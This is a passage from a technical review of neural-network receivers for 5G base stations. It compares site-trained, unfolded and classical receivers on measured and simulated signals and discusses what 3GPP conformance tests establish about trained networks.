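| Neural, trained on 3GPP models | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

The site-trained network also had the highest throughput at positions 2 and 3, with 23.5 and 20.6 Mb/s, though by smaller margins. At position 4 it carried four times as much data as the classical receiver.

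The bottom row matters more for assurance. It shows another neural receiver, which delivered about 40% less than the classical receiver at positions 1 and 4 and nothing at position 5. An engineer who had seen only the top row might have concluded that neural receivers work well in corridors, but that result applies to one set of weights. With a different set, the large gain over the classical receiver became a large loss.

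Several features of the test exaggerate the differences. The data rate setting was fixed, so a receiver that could not decode at that setting delivered little or no data. A live base station would have switched to a more robust setting, and the phone at position 5 would probably have kept some service. The classical receiver was the simple kind, and each end of the link used a single antenna. The two neural receivers may also have differed in more than their training channels, because Chen and colleagues developed a three-stage training schedule for their own network and describe the other only as the original receiver.

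All five positions are also inside the corridor that the training data describe. The only distribution shift for the site-trained network was the difference between the 3D model and the real corridor. The network performed well despite this difference, but the test did not measure how it would perform on the next floor.

### Standard channel models as training data

The 3GPP-trained network's poor performance may be related to what the standard models contain, and these models come in two kinds. A link-level model fixes the strength and delay of every echo and randomly varies only its fading. A scenario-level model also randomly generates new echoes for each position of the phone.

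Böck, Kasibovic and Utschick argue in *Wireless Channel Modeling for Machine Learning* (2025) that link-level models are unsuitable for training or evaluating neural networks, first because of distribution shift. Echo strengths and delays stay constant only while a phone moves by a few wavelengths, so a link-level dataset is equivalent to measurements from one fixed spot. At 3.5 GHz a wavelength is less than 9 cm, so once the phone has moved a metre or so, the network is working outside its training data.

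Their second reason concerns comparisons with classical methods. A link-level model represents the channel as a sum of echoes with fixed delays and Gaussian or nearly Gaussian amplitudes, so the channel is also Gaussian or nearly so. No estimator beats LMMSE on a Gaussian channel, so a network can at most match it.

Böck and colleagues computed an LMMSE estimator from the same 60,000 simulated channels they used to train a neural estimator. At 10 dB, the LMMSE estimator had the lower error on all five link-level models. On the first, its normalised error was 0.0092, against 0.0120 for the network. On ray-traced channels from a model of Boston, which are not Gaussian, the network had a much lower error than the LMMSE estimator. Böck and colleagues conclude that link-level simulations offer "limited to no evidence" of how a learned method would perform in practice.

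Wiesmayr and colleagues trained their 2024 network on a scenario-level model but tested it on two link-level channels, where it nearly matched a strong LMMSE-based receiver. According to the argument of Böck and colleagues, near-parity is roughly the best result to expect on such channels, so the test gives little evidence about whether the network would do better or worse on a real street. However, the optimality proof applies to estimating the channel from known pilots. A neural receiver also uses the unknown data symbols, and that problem is not linear, so a network could still do somewhat better even on a Gaussian channel.

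Whether the critique explains the corridor result is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues do not specify which 3GPP models their comparison network was trained on. An earlier test by Nokia is more informative. In *Adapting to Reality*, Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2024) trained copies of DeepRx, each on one standard model, and tested them on signals they had recorded while walking through a steel-roofed building with an antenna.

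Many copies of the neural receiver beat the classical least-squares receiver. Two of the copies trained on link-level models with a direct line of sight did worse than the classical receiver at high SNR, and two others trained on such models did poorly although their training had appeared to converge normally. Some copies barely improved on random guessing. These failures were not visible in the training curves, because the networks had learned their simulated channels well.

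A copy trained on a random mixture of the link-level models did as well as the best single-model copies. This fits the critique, because mixing the models varies the echoes as a scenario-level model does. The same test also counts against matching training data to the site as closely as possible. The people carrying the antenna moved at less than 3 m/s, yet copies trained only on speeds below 3 m/s did worse than those trained on speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. Luostari and colleagues suggest that the simulator missed some features of the real building and that the wider range happened to cover them. In the corridor, by contrast, a narrow but detailed model of the site worked much better than general training. One building and one corridor are not enough evidence to say when each approach is better.

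### When measured data makes a network worse

Real measurements include effects that simulators leave out, but a Nokia and Aalto University study from August 2026 found that their benefit in training depends on what the network is trained to produce. For *Input-Correlated Supervision Noise Limits the Benefits of OTA Training for Learned Receivers*, Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2026) collected about 44,000 slots in urban, suburban, rural and industrial areas. They trained two networks of similar size. One was a complete receiver that learned to output the transmitted bits. The other learned to output the channel, which a conventional equaliser then used. They varied the share of measured slots in each network's training data from 0 to 100% and used simulated data for the rest.

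The complete receiver improved with every increase in the share of measured training data. To reach a 1% bit error rate before error correction, it needed an SNR of 15.38 dB after training on simulation alone and 14.77 dB after training on measurements alone. The channel estimator did best at high SNR with 40% measured data. With 100% measured data it needed 16.07 dB, worse than the 15.86 dB it needed with none.

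The cause lies in the labels. The true channel h is known in a simulation, but in the field the best available label is the received value divided by the transmitted symbol, y/x, which equals h plus noise. The same noise is in the network's input, so the network can reduce its training error by learning to reproduce it. Collecting more measurements does not correct this.

The single-pilot example from the previous section, at an SNR of 10 dB, shows the effect. Suppose that the only label available is the raw pilot estimate z itself:

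| Estimator | Error against the measured label | Error against the true channel |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate, weight 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| LMMSE, weight 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.091 |

The raw estimate matches the measured label perfectly and the LMMSE estimate does not, but the LMMSE estimate is closer to the true channel. An engineer who validated channel estimators against such labels would choose the wrong one, and a larger test set would only make the engineer more confident in the choice. Luostari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their networks on bit errors.

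They also tested the explanation in simulation, where they could control the label noise. Independent label noise raised the estimator's error by at most 0.5 dB compared with clean labels. Label noise of the same power raised it by 1.8 to 2.7 dB at SNRs of 5 to 15 dB when the same noise was also in the input. Smoothing the field labels to remove some of their noise helped at every share of measured data.

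Transmitted bits make better labels because a CRC can confirm them, but relying on that check again leaves hard slots out of the data. Luostari and colleagues kept only slots that passed. Fewer than 1% failed, partly because they used a very robust code, and they acknowledge that the filter may bias the data slightly towards easier conditions. They did not store the rejected slots, so no one can now find out what those had in common.

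### Transfer to an eighth site

The same group used its measurements to test how much training at some sites helps at another. In *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (October 2026), Luostari, Korpi and colleagues divided the data into eight sites and held one back, an industrial area with scattered steel halls, because it was the least like the others. They had measured it only from a vehicle. They trained one receiver design in four ways, repeating each from five random starting points.

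The table gives the advantage of each over a least-squares receiver, in decibels, at a 1% bit error rate before error correction. This operating point represents links with little redundancy.

| Training data | Held-out industrial site | Seven other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| Seven other sites | 2.44 | 2.58 |
| All eight sites together | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Seven sites, then fine-tuning on the eighth | 2.91 | 2.47 |

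Measurements from other sites improved performance at the new site by only 0.12 dB. A thousand measurements from the site itself added 0.29 dB when the researchers included them in the general training set and 0.47 dB when they used them for fine-tuning. But where the signal was weaker and the bit error rate was 10%, the other sites supplied most of the gain, and local data added less than 0.1 dB.

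Fine-tuning also made the receiver 0.11 dB worse at the seven original sites, an effect Luostari and colleagues call spatial forgetting. Training on all eight sites together caused no measurable loss, presumably because the original sites stayed in every round of training.

A loss of 0.1 dB is small, and the fine-tuned network was still about 0.4 dB better at the old sites than the one trained only in simulation. The result is therefore compatible with that of Baytekin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning in one place helped in others. Their network started from simulation, so it had learned little about real sites that fine-tuning could erase. However, 0.1 dB is an average over seven sites, and the loss at one of them could be larger.

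Forgetting can also be much worse. In 2024 simulations by Wiesmayr and colleagues, as a network improved on ray-traced channels from central Munich, it did worse on the standard city channel model it was first trained on. The loss was greater with smaller training sets. With only 100 or 200 examples, training for more than 1,000 steps made the network worse even in Munich, because it began to memorise the examples.

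The October study holds back only one site, which is both the only industrial site and the only one measured entirely from a vehicle, so no one can tell which of the two made it different. All eight sites used the same radio hardware. The study split its measurements at random rather than by route, so the fine-tuning and test slots may come from the same stretches of road. If they do, part of the 0.47 dB comes from learning those stretches rather than the site as a whole.

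Performance can also depend on the time between tuning and testing. When Wiesmayr and colleagues tested fine-tuned weights on data from a campaign more than six months apart from the one used for tuning, the weights did somewhat worse than freshly tuned ones but still beat the untuned network.

### One set of weights per site

Local data helped in each of the studies, which gives operators a reason to use a separate set of weights at every site. An operator with 10,000 sites would then run 10,000 different receivers. They would share a design and a training recipe, but the corridor test shows how different two neural receivers can be when their weights differ.

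A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents cases, in fields from medical imaging to language processing, where such models behaved very differently in use. In the October study, training from five random starting points gave receivers that performed almost identically, with a spread of about 0.04 dB at the industrial site. This is reassuring about conditions like those in the test set, but it is weaker evidence about other conditions, where such models tend to diverge.

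One large network for all sites would avoid having many models, but it would need more computation and energy, and the 1 ms limit leaves little time for the extra computation. *Position Paper* (2025), on machine learning for the radio link, describes specialised models as no simpler, because they need a way to detect distribution shift and rules for when to switch or retrain.

Continual updating makes the problem worse. Obeed and Jian simulated a receiver that kept learning while in service. In one experiment it updated its weights every 32 slots, or 16 ms, which is about 60 times per second. When they abruptly raised the delay spread by 150 ns, the receiver's bit error rate fell back below 0.1% within 200 ms, whereas a fixed network never recovered. With weights changing this often, a test of any one set would be out of date before engineers had read the result.

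Learning in service can also make a receiver worse. Obeed and Jian compared their own method of obtaining labels with a scheme like those above, in which the receiver takes its labels from blocks it has decoded. At high SNR, the decoded-block scheme worked as well as their method or slightly better. But in a noisier simulation, its bit error rate reached 11% as the delay spread grew, against 4.5% for a network that never updated. They attribute this to wrong labels from failed decoding, but the cause is uncertain because they also report discarding blocks that failed the integrity check, which should have removed nearly all the wrong labels.

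Obeed and Jian's method uses some of the pilots as labels, since the base station already knows them. It kept the error below 0.9% in the same simulation. It works best with pilots that vary randomly in position and value, which existing 5G phones do not send. After a small change of 50 ns, which the original network handled almost without error, constant updating introduced errors in about two bits in 10,000. They recommend updating only when a detector finds that the channel has changed, so the safety of the receiver would then depend on the detector too.

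For these reasons, an error rate measured on one set of weights applies to those weights rather than to the product in general. It holds only at that site, at the data rates and signal levels tested, and while the site stays much the same. An operator could test each new set of weights on recent recordings from its own site before switching it on. Such a test takes little effort, but it can only include conditions already recorded there. A later section describes what 3GPP foresees after an update.

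The other possibility is to collect evidence about the training recipe rather than about any one result. An operator would apply the same recipe at many sites, measure each outcome on data from days and routes that were not used in training, and count how often fine-tuning made performance worse. Each site would then provide only one data point, and sites are expensive. If the recipe succeeded at all 20 of 20 randomly chosen sites, the operator could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail at fewer than about 14% of sites. The October study has the best data on transfer so far, but it covers only one site.

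## Receivers that keep part of the classical structure

An operator with thousands of sites has less to check after each retraining if retraining can change only a small part of the receiver. Engineers can limit what changes by keeping every step of a known algorithm and training only a few constants, or by inserting a small network at one point in a classical chain and leaving the rest fixed.

### Training the constants of a known algorithm

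Many classical algorithms repeat the same few steps, improving a guess each time. Deep unfolding fixes the number of repetitions, arranges them like the layers of a neural network, and uses training to choose constants that a designer would otherwise set by hand. *Deep Unfolding for Communications Systems* (Balatsoukas-Stimming and Studer, 2019) surveys its use in separating signals at multi-antenna base stations and in decoding error-correcting codes.

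One example starts from orthogonal approximate message passing (OAMP), an algorithm that separates phones transmitting on the same elements. It begins with a guess x̂ = 0 for the transmitted symbols and repeats two steps. The first is

r = x̂ + γ·W·(y − H·x̂)

The term in brackets is the part of the received signal that the current guess does not account for, and W is an LMMSE-type matrix that turns it into a correction. The second step moves each entry of r towards nearby constellation points, which gives the next x̂.

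In the original algorithm, γ is 1. *Model-Driven Deep Learning for MIMO Detection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2019) makes γ and three other constants trainable in each repetition, so a detector with four repetitions has 16 trained numbers. With the constants at their default values, the detector is exactly the original algorithm. In simulations with estimated channels and 16-QAM, the trained version reached a 1% bit error rate with about 2.1 dB less SNR than the untrained one.

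The original algorithm is provably optimal for very large antenna arrays and for channel matrices that are "unitarily invariant", which roughly means that the channel favours no direction. After each repetition, the algorithm estimates its own remaining error, and the second step depends on this estimate. He and colleagues rederived the estimate with γ included, but then replaced γ in that formula with a separate trained constant because this worked better in simulation. The error estimate is therefore partly tuned, and engineers can no longer treat it as a derived figure.

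The premise that the channel favours no direction causes more trouble, because phones in the same street reach the mast from similar angles. On a realistic 3GPP channel model, the trained detector gained only a little over the untrained algorithm and over a plain LMMSE detector. In *Adaptive Neural Signal Detection for Massive MIMO*, Khani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version with two trained constants per repetition on such channels. At a symbol error rate of 0.1%, it needed 5 to 7 dB more SNR than the best possible detector. *Leveraging Deep Neural Networks for Massive MIMO Data Detection* (2022) attributes the loss to the same premise.

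DUIDD, the unfolded receiver in the measured comparison below, starts from a different algorithm, iterative detection and decoding. Ordinarily, the detector passes soft bits to the decoder once. In iterative detection and decoding, the decoder also returns improved soft bits, which the detector uses to subtract the other phones' signals more accurately on its next pass. In *DUIDD*, Wiesmayr, Dick and colleagues (2022) trained the constants that scale the soft bits passed in each direction and those that damp the decoder's updates. There are two damping constants for each of twelve decoding rounds, which makes 24 of the roughly 30 trained numbers.

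In simulations on ray-traced channels from Rosslyn, Virginia, DUIDD needed 1.2 dB less SNR than untuned iterative detection to reach a BLER of 1%, and 2.8 dB less than a receiver that detects and decodes once. Both iterative receivers ran two detection stages, which took a little over twice as much detection arithmetic as the one-pass receiver.

Unfolding preserves two parts of the classical guarantee fairly well. Engineers still know the physical conditions on which the parent algorithm depends, and they can inspect each step when something fails, because its output is still a symbol estimate, a noise variance or a soft bit. They lose the calculated error figure, if the parent had one, and have to simulate what happens when one of the conditions does not hold. *Deep Unfolding* (2025) reviews convergence proofs for some unfolded algorithms and bounds on their errors on new data, and describes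 the theory as an ongoing area of research. Even a complete convergence proof would show only that the algorithm solves its mathematical problem, which may not match the channel at a given mast.

### A small network inside a classical chain

Abdollahpour, Bertuletti and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute&Memory Efficient Model-Driven Neural 5G Receiver for Edge AI-assisted RAN*, call their design MDX, for model-driven neural receiver. It works as follows:

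1. It computes least-squares channel estimates at the pilots, interpolates between them and runs a conventional LMMSE equaliser.
2. For each phone, it subtracts the other phones' estimated signals and treats the phone's own estimated data symbols as extra pilots. This produces a second channel estimate, which covers every data element but is noisy and has the wrong scale.
3. A network of four small blocks combines the two estimates into a refined one.
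4. A second LMMSE equaliser and a conventional demapper use the refined estimate to produce soft bits.

The whole design has about 2,700 trained parameters. Seven tables, each with one entry for every position in a resource block, account for 1,176 of them. Three of the tables scale the noise variances that the equalisers and the demapper use, because the channel estimate is less accurate far from a pilot. An LMMSE channel estimator would calculate the same correction with a formula, as the diagonal of its error matrix C.

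In simulation with two phones and four antennas, MDX performed about as well as LMMSE channel estimation with K-Best detection at 16-QAM and 64-QAM. It performed better than NVIDIA's neural receiver at 64-QAM and worse at QPSK, while using 106 times less arithmetic. It also worked with four phones and sixteen antennas without retraining. These tests used a link-level channel model, on which, according to Böck and colleagues, a learned method can at best roughly match an LMMSE receiver.

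In MDX, engineers can inspect one quantity, the refined channel estimate. They know exactly how the equaliser will use it, but they have no formula for its error. The equaliser also gives little protection against such errors, because it computes its confidence from the same estimate. If the estimate's phase were wrong by a quarter turn, every QPSK point would land on a different valid point, and the soft bits would be as large as if they were correct. A classical chain has the same weakness, but engineers can calculate how large its estimation errors are likely to be.

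### Three designs on the same recorded signals

In September 2026, Wiesmayr and colleagues compared these designs on measured 5G signals. They used the ETH Zurich testbed and the scoring method of the March study, which is set up so that the reference receiver loses about 10% of the test blocks. They had made the recordings in June 2026 by carrying two phones around a small laboratory and part of an office floor: a Samsung Galaxy S23 sending one data stream and a Google Pixel 9 Pro sending two. They split each recording in time, using one part for tuning and the other for testing, so both parts came from the same phone and the same walk. All the receivers had first been trained on 3GPP's city model and started from least-squares channel estimates.

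| Receiver | Numbers that tuning can change | Effect of site tuning on block error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DUIDD | 30 | Lower by 0.004 (laboratory, two streams) |
| MDX | 2,500 | 0.351 to 0.237 (laboratory, one stream); 0.463 to 0.240 (office, one stream) |
| Neural, two rounds | 120,000 | Lower by about a third (laboratory, one stream); more than a third (two streams) |
| Neural, eight rounds | 440,000 | Lower by about a third (laboratory, one stream); more than a third (two streams) |

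Tuning greatly improved MDX, but the tuned version still lost more than twice as many blocks as the reference receiver. The neural receivers lost fewer blocks than MDX before and after tuning, and fewer than DUIDD. With two streams, the tuned eight-round network clearly beat the reference, but the two-round network, which is closer to what a base station can run in time, did not.

Wiesmayr and colleagues suggest that DUIDD gained so little because it has so few constants to adjust. This is partly an advantage for assurance, because if site tuning hardly changes a receiver, the operator can skip it, install the same 30 constants everywhere and test them once.

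The neural receivers also did not need separate weights for each transmission mode. A network tuned on one-stream and two-stream data together had a block error rate within 0.019 of one tuned for two streams alone. The earlier finding that tuned weights still beat the pretrained network when more than six months separated the tuning and test recordings comes only from the fully neural receivers, so how long a tuned MDX remains useful is unknown. The gap most visibly harmed the two-round network when the researchers tuned it on November 2025 recordings and tested it on June 2026 recordings.

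### Learning the site's statistics

The same study also adapted a classical receiver to the site without training a network. The researchers used their fine-tuning recordings to estimate the covariances that the LMMSE channel estimator needs.

In the single-pilot example, the raw pilot estimate z is the channel plus noise, so its average power is r + s. The researchers measured s from the last symbol of each slot, which contained only noise, and subtracting it leaves r. They estimated the correlations between antennas, between subcarriers and between symbols in the same way. A phone's pilots occupy only every second subcarrier, so the researchers filled in half of the frequency correlations by averaging neighbouring values.

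This avoids the problem that Luostari and colleagues found with noisy channel labels, because a covariance is an average over many slots and engineers can subtract the average contribution of the noise. Small errors in the covariance estimate also have little effect. If the estimate of r in the 10 dB example is 10% too low, the channel error rises from 0.0909 to 0.0910.

Large errors in the assumed covariances matter a great deal. When the researchers took the covariances from 3GPP's city model instead, the estimator lost more blocks than raw pilot estimates did on the one-stream recordings, made at a target SNR of 5 dB, but fewer on the two-stream recordings, made at 12 dB. The formula in the earlier section predicts this, because the estimator depends more heavily on its assumed statistics when noise is strong. Replacing the city-model covariances with measured ones cut the block error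 rate by 0.72 with one stream and by 0.26 with two. The 0.72 reduction reflects the city model's poor fit to that room more than the new estimator's quality, but the receiver with measured covariances closely matched the reference.

The researchers then combined what the receiver had learned about the site with ordinary, analytically derived iterative detection, which has no trained constants, and tested it on the two-stream laboratory recordings. The block error rate was 0.09 with one detection stage, slightly better than the reference, and 0.06 with four, the lowest in the study.

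Engineers can therefore still calculate the channel estimator's expected error and how much wrong covariances would increase it. They can also recompute the covariances every month and compare them with the old ones, which would show whether the site has changed in a way that matters to the receiver. Some errors are visible in the matrices themselves. For example, a true covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the researchers set any that appeared to zero. These calculations and checks don't apply to the iterative stages that follow, for which engineers still rely on simulation and measurement.

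The result has several weaknesses. Because the LMMSE code was slow, the researchers used smaller test sets than in the tuning experiments, and they advise care in comparing absolute error rates between the two. With 500 independent blocks, for instance, a measured rate of 0.06 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.04 to 0.08. The receivers also used different decoders, which probably put the winning receiver at a disadvantage, because the neural and reference receivers had a decoder that usually performs better. The neural receivers did not use the improved channel estimates, which might have helped them too. The study covers two indoor sites, and the 0.06 comes from one phone in one small room.

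Computation is the main practical obstacle. Each extra detection stage needs more matrix inversions. Wiesmayr and colleagues earlier found that, with four phones and sixteen antennas, three stages took 3.5 times as much detection arithmetic as one. No one has shown the four-stage receiver working within a base station's time limit. But the one-stage version already matched the reference, so most of the benefit does not depend on iteration.

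A network can also help design a filter without processing the signal itself. Ha and colleagues train networks to produce the filter's coefficients, and their penalty formula covers any fixed linear filter. If such a network makes a mistake, the result is a poor linear filter, and engineers can calculate its penalty for any covariance they think plausible.

### Whether fewer trained parameters mean more assurance

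A receiver with 30 trained numbers is in some respects easier to trust than one with 440,000. It needs less data, it has less capacity to memorise examples, and engineers can read all 30 values. DUIDD's damping constants, for example, must lie between 0 and 1. Constants tuned under one condition can also work under others. He and colleagues trained their detector at one SNR and one level of antenna correlation, and it lost only about 0.3 dB when the correlation changed. When trained on 16-QAM and tested on QPSK, it lost 0.4 dB.

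But those tests used only one family of simulated channels. On realistic channels, the detectors with two or four constants per repetition did poorly because they kept an assumption from the classical algorithm that was false there, and a few constants could not correct for it. Khani and colleagues also tested DetNet, which has between one and ten million parameters depending on the system, but its training was unstable on the same channels. Their own detector, MMNet, came within 1.5 dB of the best possible detector by retraining for every channel, so engineers have no fixed set of constants to test.

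The measured comparison gives a clearer counterexample. The covariance between subcarriers alone has 3,276 complex entries, more than MDX has trained parameters, yet the receiver that uses it has the better guarantee. Conversely, in the one-pilot example, getting the single number r wrong by a factor of ten tripled the error.

It matters more whether engineers can check a learned number against something other than the receiver's error rate. They can measure a covariance at the site without running the receiver. DUIDD's constants have known roles but no correct values outside the receiver. Engineers can check the weights in MDX's network only through the channel estimate the weights jointly produce, and field data don't include the true channel to compare it with.

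### Where full replacement still has a case

The classical result came from a slow-moving phone indoors, with ordinary pilots and no reported problems from amplifier distortion. Hardware distortion violates the linear model, and better covariances cannot correct for that. Luostari and colleagues (August 2026) transmitted through a real power amplifier, and their recordings include its distortion along with phase noise and other hardware impairments. A complete neural receiver needed 0.75 dB less SNR than the best version of a similarly sized network that only estimated the channel for a conventional equaliser, and about 1.3 dB less than a classical receiver that reuses its own symbol decisions as pilots.

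The researchers think the complete receiver did better partly because it compensated for hardware faults after the channel estimate, but they could not separate this from other differences between the networks. When both networks had been trained only on simulation, the gap on the recorded signals was already 0.48 dB. The researchers also did not test an LMMSE estimator with site covariances, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain against one.

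Fast movement is another candidate. In simulations by Shafi and colleagues, a least-squares receiver needed an SNR of 4.1 dB for a 10% BLER at 10 metres per second and 5.9 dB at 50. At 100 metres per second, raising the SNR eventually stopped reducing its error rate. The neural receiver's requirement rose by less than 0.3 dB over the same range. The comparison is weak, though, because least squares with interpolation uses no channel statistics, and an LMMSE estimator designed for fast channels would probably close part of the gap.

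The case is stronger when the system sends fewer pilots. Shafi and colleagues describe a scheme that adds pilots on top of the data, so no resource elements carry only pilots. With QPSK and a phone moving at 3 m/s, a neural receiver using this scheme reached a 10% BLER at about 3.1 dB, slightly better than an LMMSE equaliser with ordinary pilots and perfect channel knowledge. The least-squares receiver with ordinary pilots needed 6.3 dB. In another simulation, a learned constellation removed the need for pilots, and the neural receiver came within 0.2 dB of K-Best detection with perfect channel knowledge.

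Both schemes change what the phone transmits, so they are options for 6G but not for existing 5G phones. They also remove a source of assurance, because without separate pilots the base station has no direct raw channel estimate from which to compute covariances or check the network's output. Shafi and colleagues warn that a shift in conditions can be especially harmful when the receiver has to infer the channel from data alone.

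A receiver may keep some classical structure even when it has few pilots. Khan, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Telling Neural Network What We Know*, calculate most of their network's weights from estimated channel statistics so that it approximates an LMMSE filter, and train only a final linear layer on the pilots as the receiver runs. They derive a bound on how closely the network can approximate that filter, but the bound does not give a block error rate. In simulations with very few pilots, the network had fewer bit errors than LMMSE and sphere-decoding receivers that used estimated channels.

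Which receiver runs faster can depend on the processor. On a graphics processor, Luostari and colleagues measured 0.9 ms per slot for their complete neural receiver and 3.3 ms for the classical receiver that reuses its decisions, although the network did about 400 times as much arithmetic. Neither program was optimised. A network suits a graphics processor because it runs as one uninterrupted sequence of similar operations, whereas the classical receiver alternates between different steps.

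Chips made for base stations are much smaller. For four phones, sixteen antennas and a full 100 MHz carrier, Abdollahpour and colleagues count 6 billion operations per slot for MDX and 398 billion for a neural receiver of NVIDIA's design. MDX would need a sustained 6 trillion operations per second to finish in 1 ms. *TensorPool* (2026) gives the same figure as the minimum for a base-station chip that runs neural models, and proposes a chip that is rated at 8.4 trillion and draws 4.3 W. The full neural receiver would need about 47 times the proposed chip's rate to finish in the same time.

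## What passing a conformance test establishes

Before selling a 5G base station, a manufacturer tests it in the laboratory using tests standardised by 3GPP. The tests for uplink data measure only how much data the base station delivers, so they apply in the same way to neural and classical receivers. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on what engineers already know about the receiver.

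Conformance means only that equipment meets a standard's requirements under the conditions the standard lists. In verification, engineers check that a product matches its own design, for instance that the receiver's channel estimates have the error that the LMMSE formula gives. In validation, they ask whether the product does what its users need where they will use it. Field performance is what an operator measures after installation.

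A receiver can pass a conformance test and still lose many blocks in the field, because the streets around a mast may not resemble the test conditions. Conversely, the network that Chen and colleagues trained for one corridor did well there but might fail a 3GPP test with longer echoes than a corridor produces.

### The test for uplink data

3GPP sets the requirements in one specification, TS 38.104, and describes the tests in another, TS 38.141. The European standards institute ETSI publishes 3GPP's specifications in Europe. Its 2023 edition of the test specification gives this procedure:

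1. Connect a signal generator, a fading simulator and a noise generator to the base station's antenna connectors.
2. Set the noise to the level listed for the bandwidth.
3. Configure the signal with a listed constellation and amount of redundancy.
4. Set the fading simulator to a listed channel profile.
5. Adjust the equipment until the SNR at the base station's input has the listed value.
6. Measure the throughput.

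The base station passes if its throughput reaches a stated share of the maximum, 70% in the main series of tests. The method is black-box, meaning the tester sees only the signal going in and the data coming out.

The profiles are link-level channel models named after their settings. TDLB100-400 has echo pattern B, a delay spread of 100 ns and a Doppler shift (the change in frequency that movement causes) of up to 400 Hz. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, that shift corresponds to a phone moving at about 34 m/s. At the same carrier frequency, TDLC300-100 has a delay spread of 300 ns and a speed of about 9 m/s, while TDLA30-10 has a delay spread of 30 ns and a speed of less than 1 m/s.

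The table lists the 70% tests for a 100 MHz carrier with 30 kHz subcarrier spacing, eight receive antennas and a phone that sends one or two data streams. The required SNRs come from 3GPP's *Big CR on PUSCH requirement with 3Tx in TS 38.104* (2026), a change request that reproduces the existing requirements. The test SNRs come from ETSI.

| Streams | Constellation | Channel profile | Required SNR (dB) | SNR in the test (dB) |
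|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QPSK | TDLB100-400 | −8.7 | −8.1 |
| 1 | 16-QAM | TDLC300-100 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 64-QAM | TDLA30-10 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 256-QAM | TDLA30-10 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| 2 | QPSK | TDLB100-400 | −5.2 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 16-QAM | TDLC300-100 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The SNR is measured per antenna, and it can be below 0 dB because the receiver combines the signals from all eight antennas. The test is 0.6 or 0.8 dB easier than the requirement, to allow for errors in the test equipment. 3GPP took at least the newest limits, which the change request adds for phones that send three streams, from a summary of simulation results rather than deriving them.

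A receiver can meet the 70% throughput threshold even if many blocks fail on the first attempt. The phone may send each block up to four times, and the maximum throughput assumes that every transmission delivers a new block. Suppose that 40% of blocks fail on the first attempt and all of those succeed on the second. Then 100 blocks take 140 transmissions, the throughput is 71% of the maximum, and the base station passes. In service, link adaptation would choose a lower data rate at that SNR. The test therefore shows that the receiver works in difficult conditions, but gives little information about how rarely it fails in easier ones.

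The specification also shortens the list of tests. At each subcarrier spacing, the tester normally uses only the widest carrier the base station supports. If a base station has more than eight antenna connectors, the tester runs the eight-antenna tests on connectors the manufacturer has declared. A neural receiver built for 64 antennas might need different weights for eight, and the tests would then measure the performance of those weights instead of the ones in service.

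ETSI lists further tests for special modes, such as high-speed trains and a service that allows a BLER of only 0.001%. Other tests check the radio hardware and require at least 95% of the maximum throughput. In one of these, an interfering signal about 20 dB stronger than the wanted one occupies neighbouring resource blocks in the same carrier. A neural receiver would have to pass that test too, because the tester measures throughput after decoding.

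### A neural receiver on test-style signals

In the hardware demonstration described earlier, NVIDIA and Rohde & Schwarz generated signals following 3GPP's conformance scenarios. Signal generators produced a standard-compliant uplink, 80 MHz wide at a carrier frequency of 2.14 GHz, from two phones transmitting on the same elements. A channel emulator added fading and noise, and a receiver with four synchronised inputs digitised the result. A workstation with a consumer graphics card then ran the neural network and the decoder.

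The close match between measured and simulated error rates is useful evidence that engineers can predict this network's laboratory performance by simulation. It is weaker evidence about the network's performance on a street, because the emulator, like the simulation, generated its channels from a model.

NVIDIA reports no formal conformance pass. The published results are curves of block error rate against signal-to-noise ratio, whereas the standard test measures throughput with retransmissions. The specification has no limits for an 80 MHz carrier. A base station whose widest carrier is 80 MHz would take the 40 MHz tests in the middle of its band, which leaves half the band untested. NVIDIA also gives no processing time for the workstation, and a real base station fails the test if it cannot keep up with the incoming slots.

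The researchers trained the network on 3GPP's urban channel model and drew new random settings at every step, so it could not adapt to a single channel. NVIDIA concludes that it generalises well to unseen channel realisations. But each new realisation is a random draw from a model, and a site that the model describes badly is a harder test.

### Why a few test points were enough

By the time a classical receiver reaches the laboratory, its algorithm is fixed, and engineers know from the algorithm's derivation how the channel estimate should behave. The conformance test is for finding problems the derivation doesn't cover, such as programming mistakes, faulty hardware or a processor that is too slow. A few test points are usually enough to expose these faults.

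Some rules in the test specification depend on knowledge of how conventional channel estimators behave. A base station that passes the high-speed train tests at 500 km/h can count the 350 km/h tests as passed. This is reasonable for an estimator designed for fast channels, because van de Beek and colleagues found that such an estimator loses little performance on slower ones. 5G also has two ways of placing a transmission and its pilots within a slot, called mapping types A and B, and a base station that supports both takes the tests for only one. The limits for the two differ by about half a decibel at most. An LMMSE estimator takes the pilot positions as inputs to its formula, so engineers expect moving the pilots to have only a small, calculable effect.

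These inferences can fail even for classical equipment. A commercial receiver may switch between algorithms at some threshold, and a badly chosen threshold could cause a failure that no listed test triggers. But engineers can look for such thresholds in the code and test on both sides of them.

### The same inference for a trained network

A pass still shows that a neural receiver with one set of weights, on one hardware platform, processed the signals in time and delivered the required throughput in each listed condition. This assumes that the network did the decoding. If the base station also contains a classical receiver as a fallback, a black-box test cannot show which receiver decoded the blocks.

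Passing a conformance test is much weaker evidence of performance under conditions the test does not list. Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*, by three of the company's standards specialists, says existing test methods were designed for deterministic, analytical algorithms and warns that a learned feature may meet the current requirements and still perform poorly in the field. Its examples are functions such as predicting the best antenna beam, but the same problem applies to a receiver.

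A neural receiver may pass a conformance test because it was trained on the test conditions. 3GPP publishes the full test set-up, including the starting value of the pilot sequence, so a manufacturer could train on exactly the channel profiles used in the test. This could happen without any intention to cheat, since standard channel models are a common source of training data. Such a network would probably pass, but it might still perform poorly elsewhere. In the building that Luostari and colleagues studied, two copies of DeepRx, each trained on a single link-level model, did worse than a simple classical receiver at high SNR.

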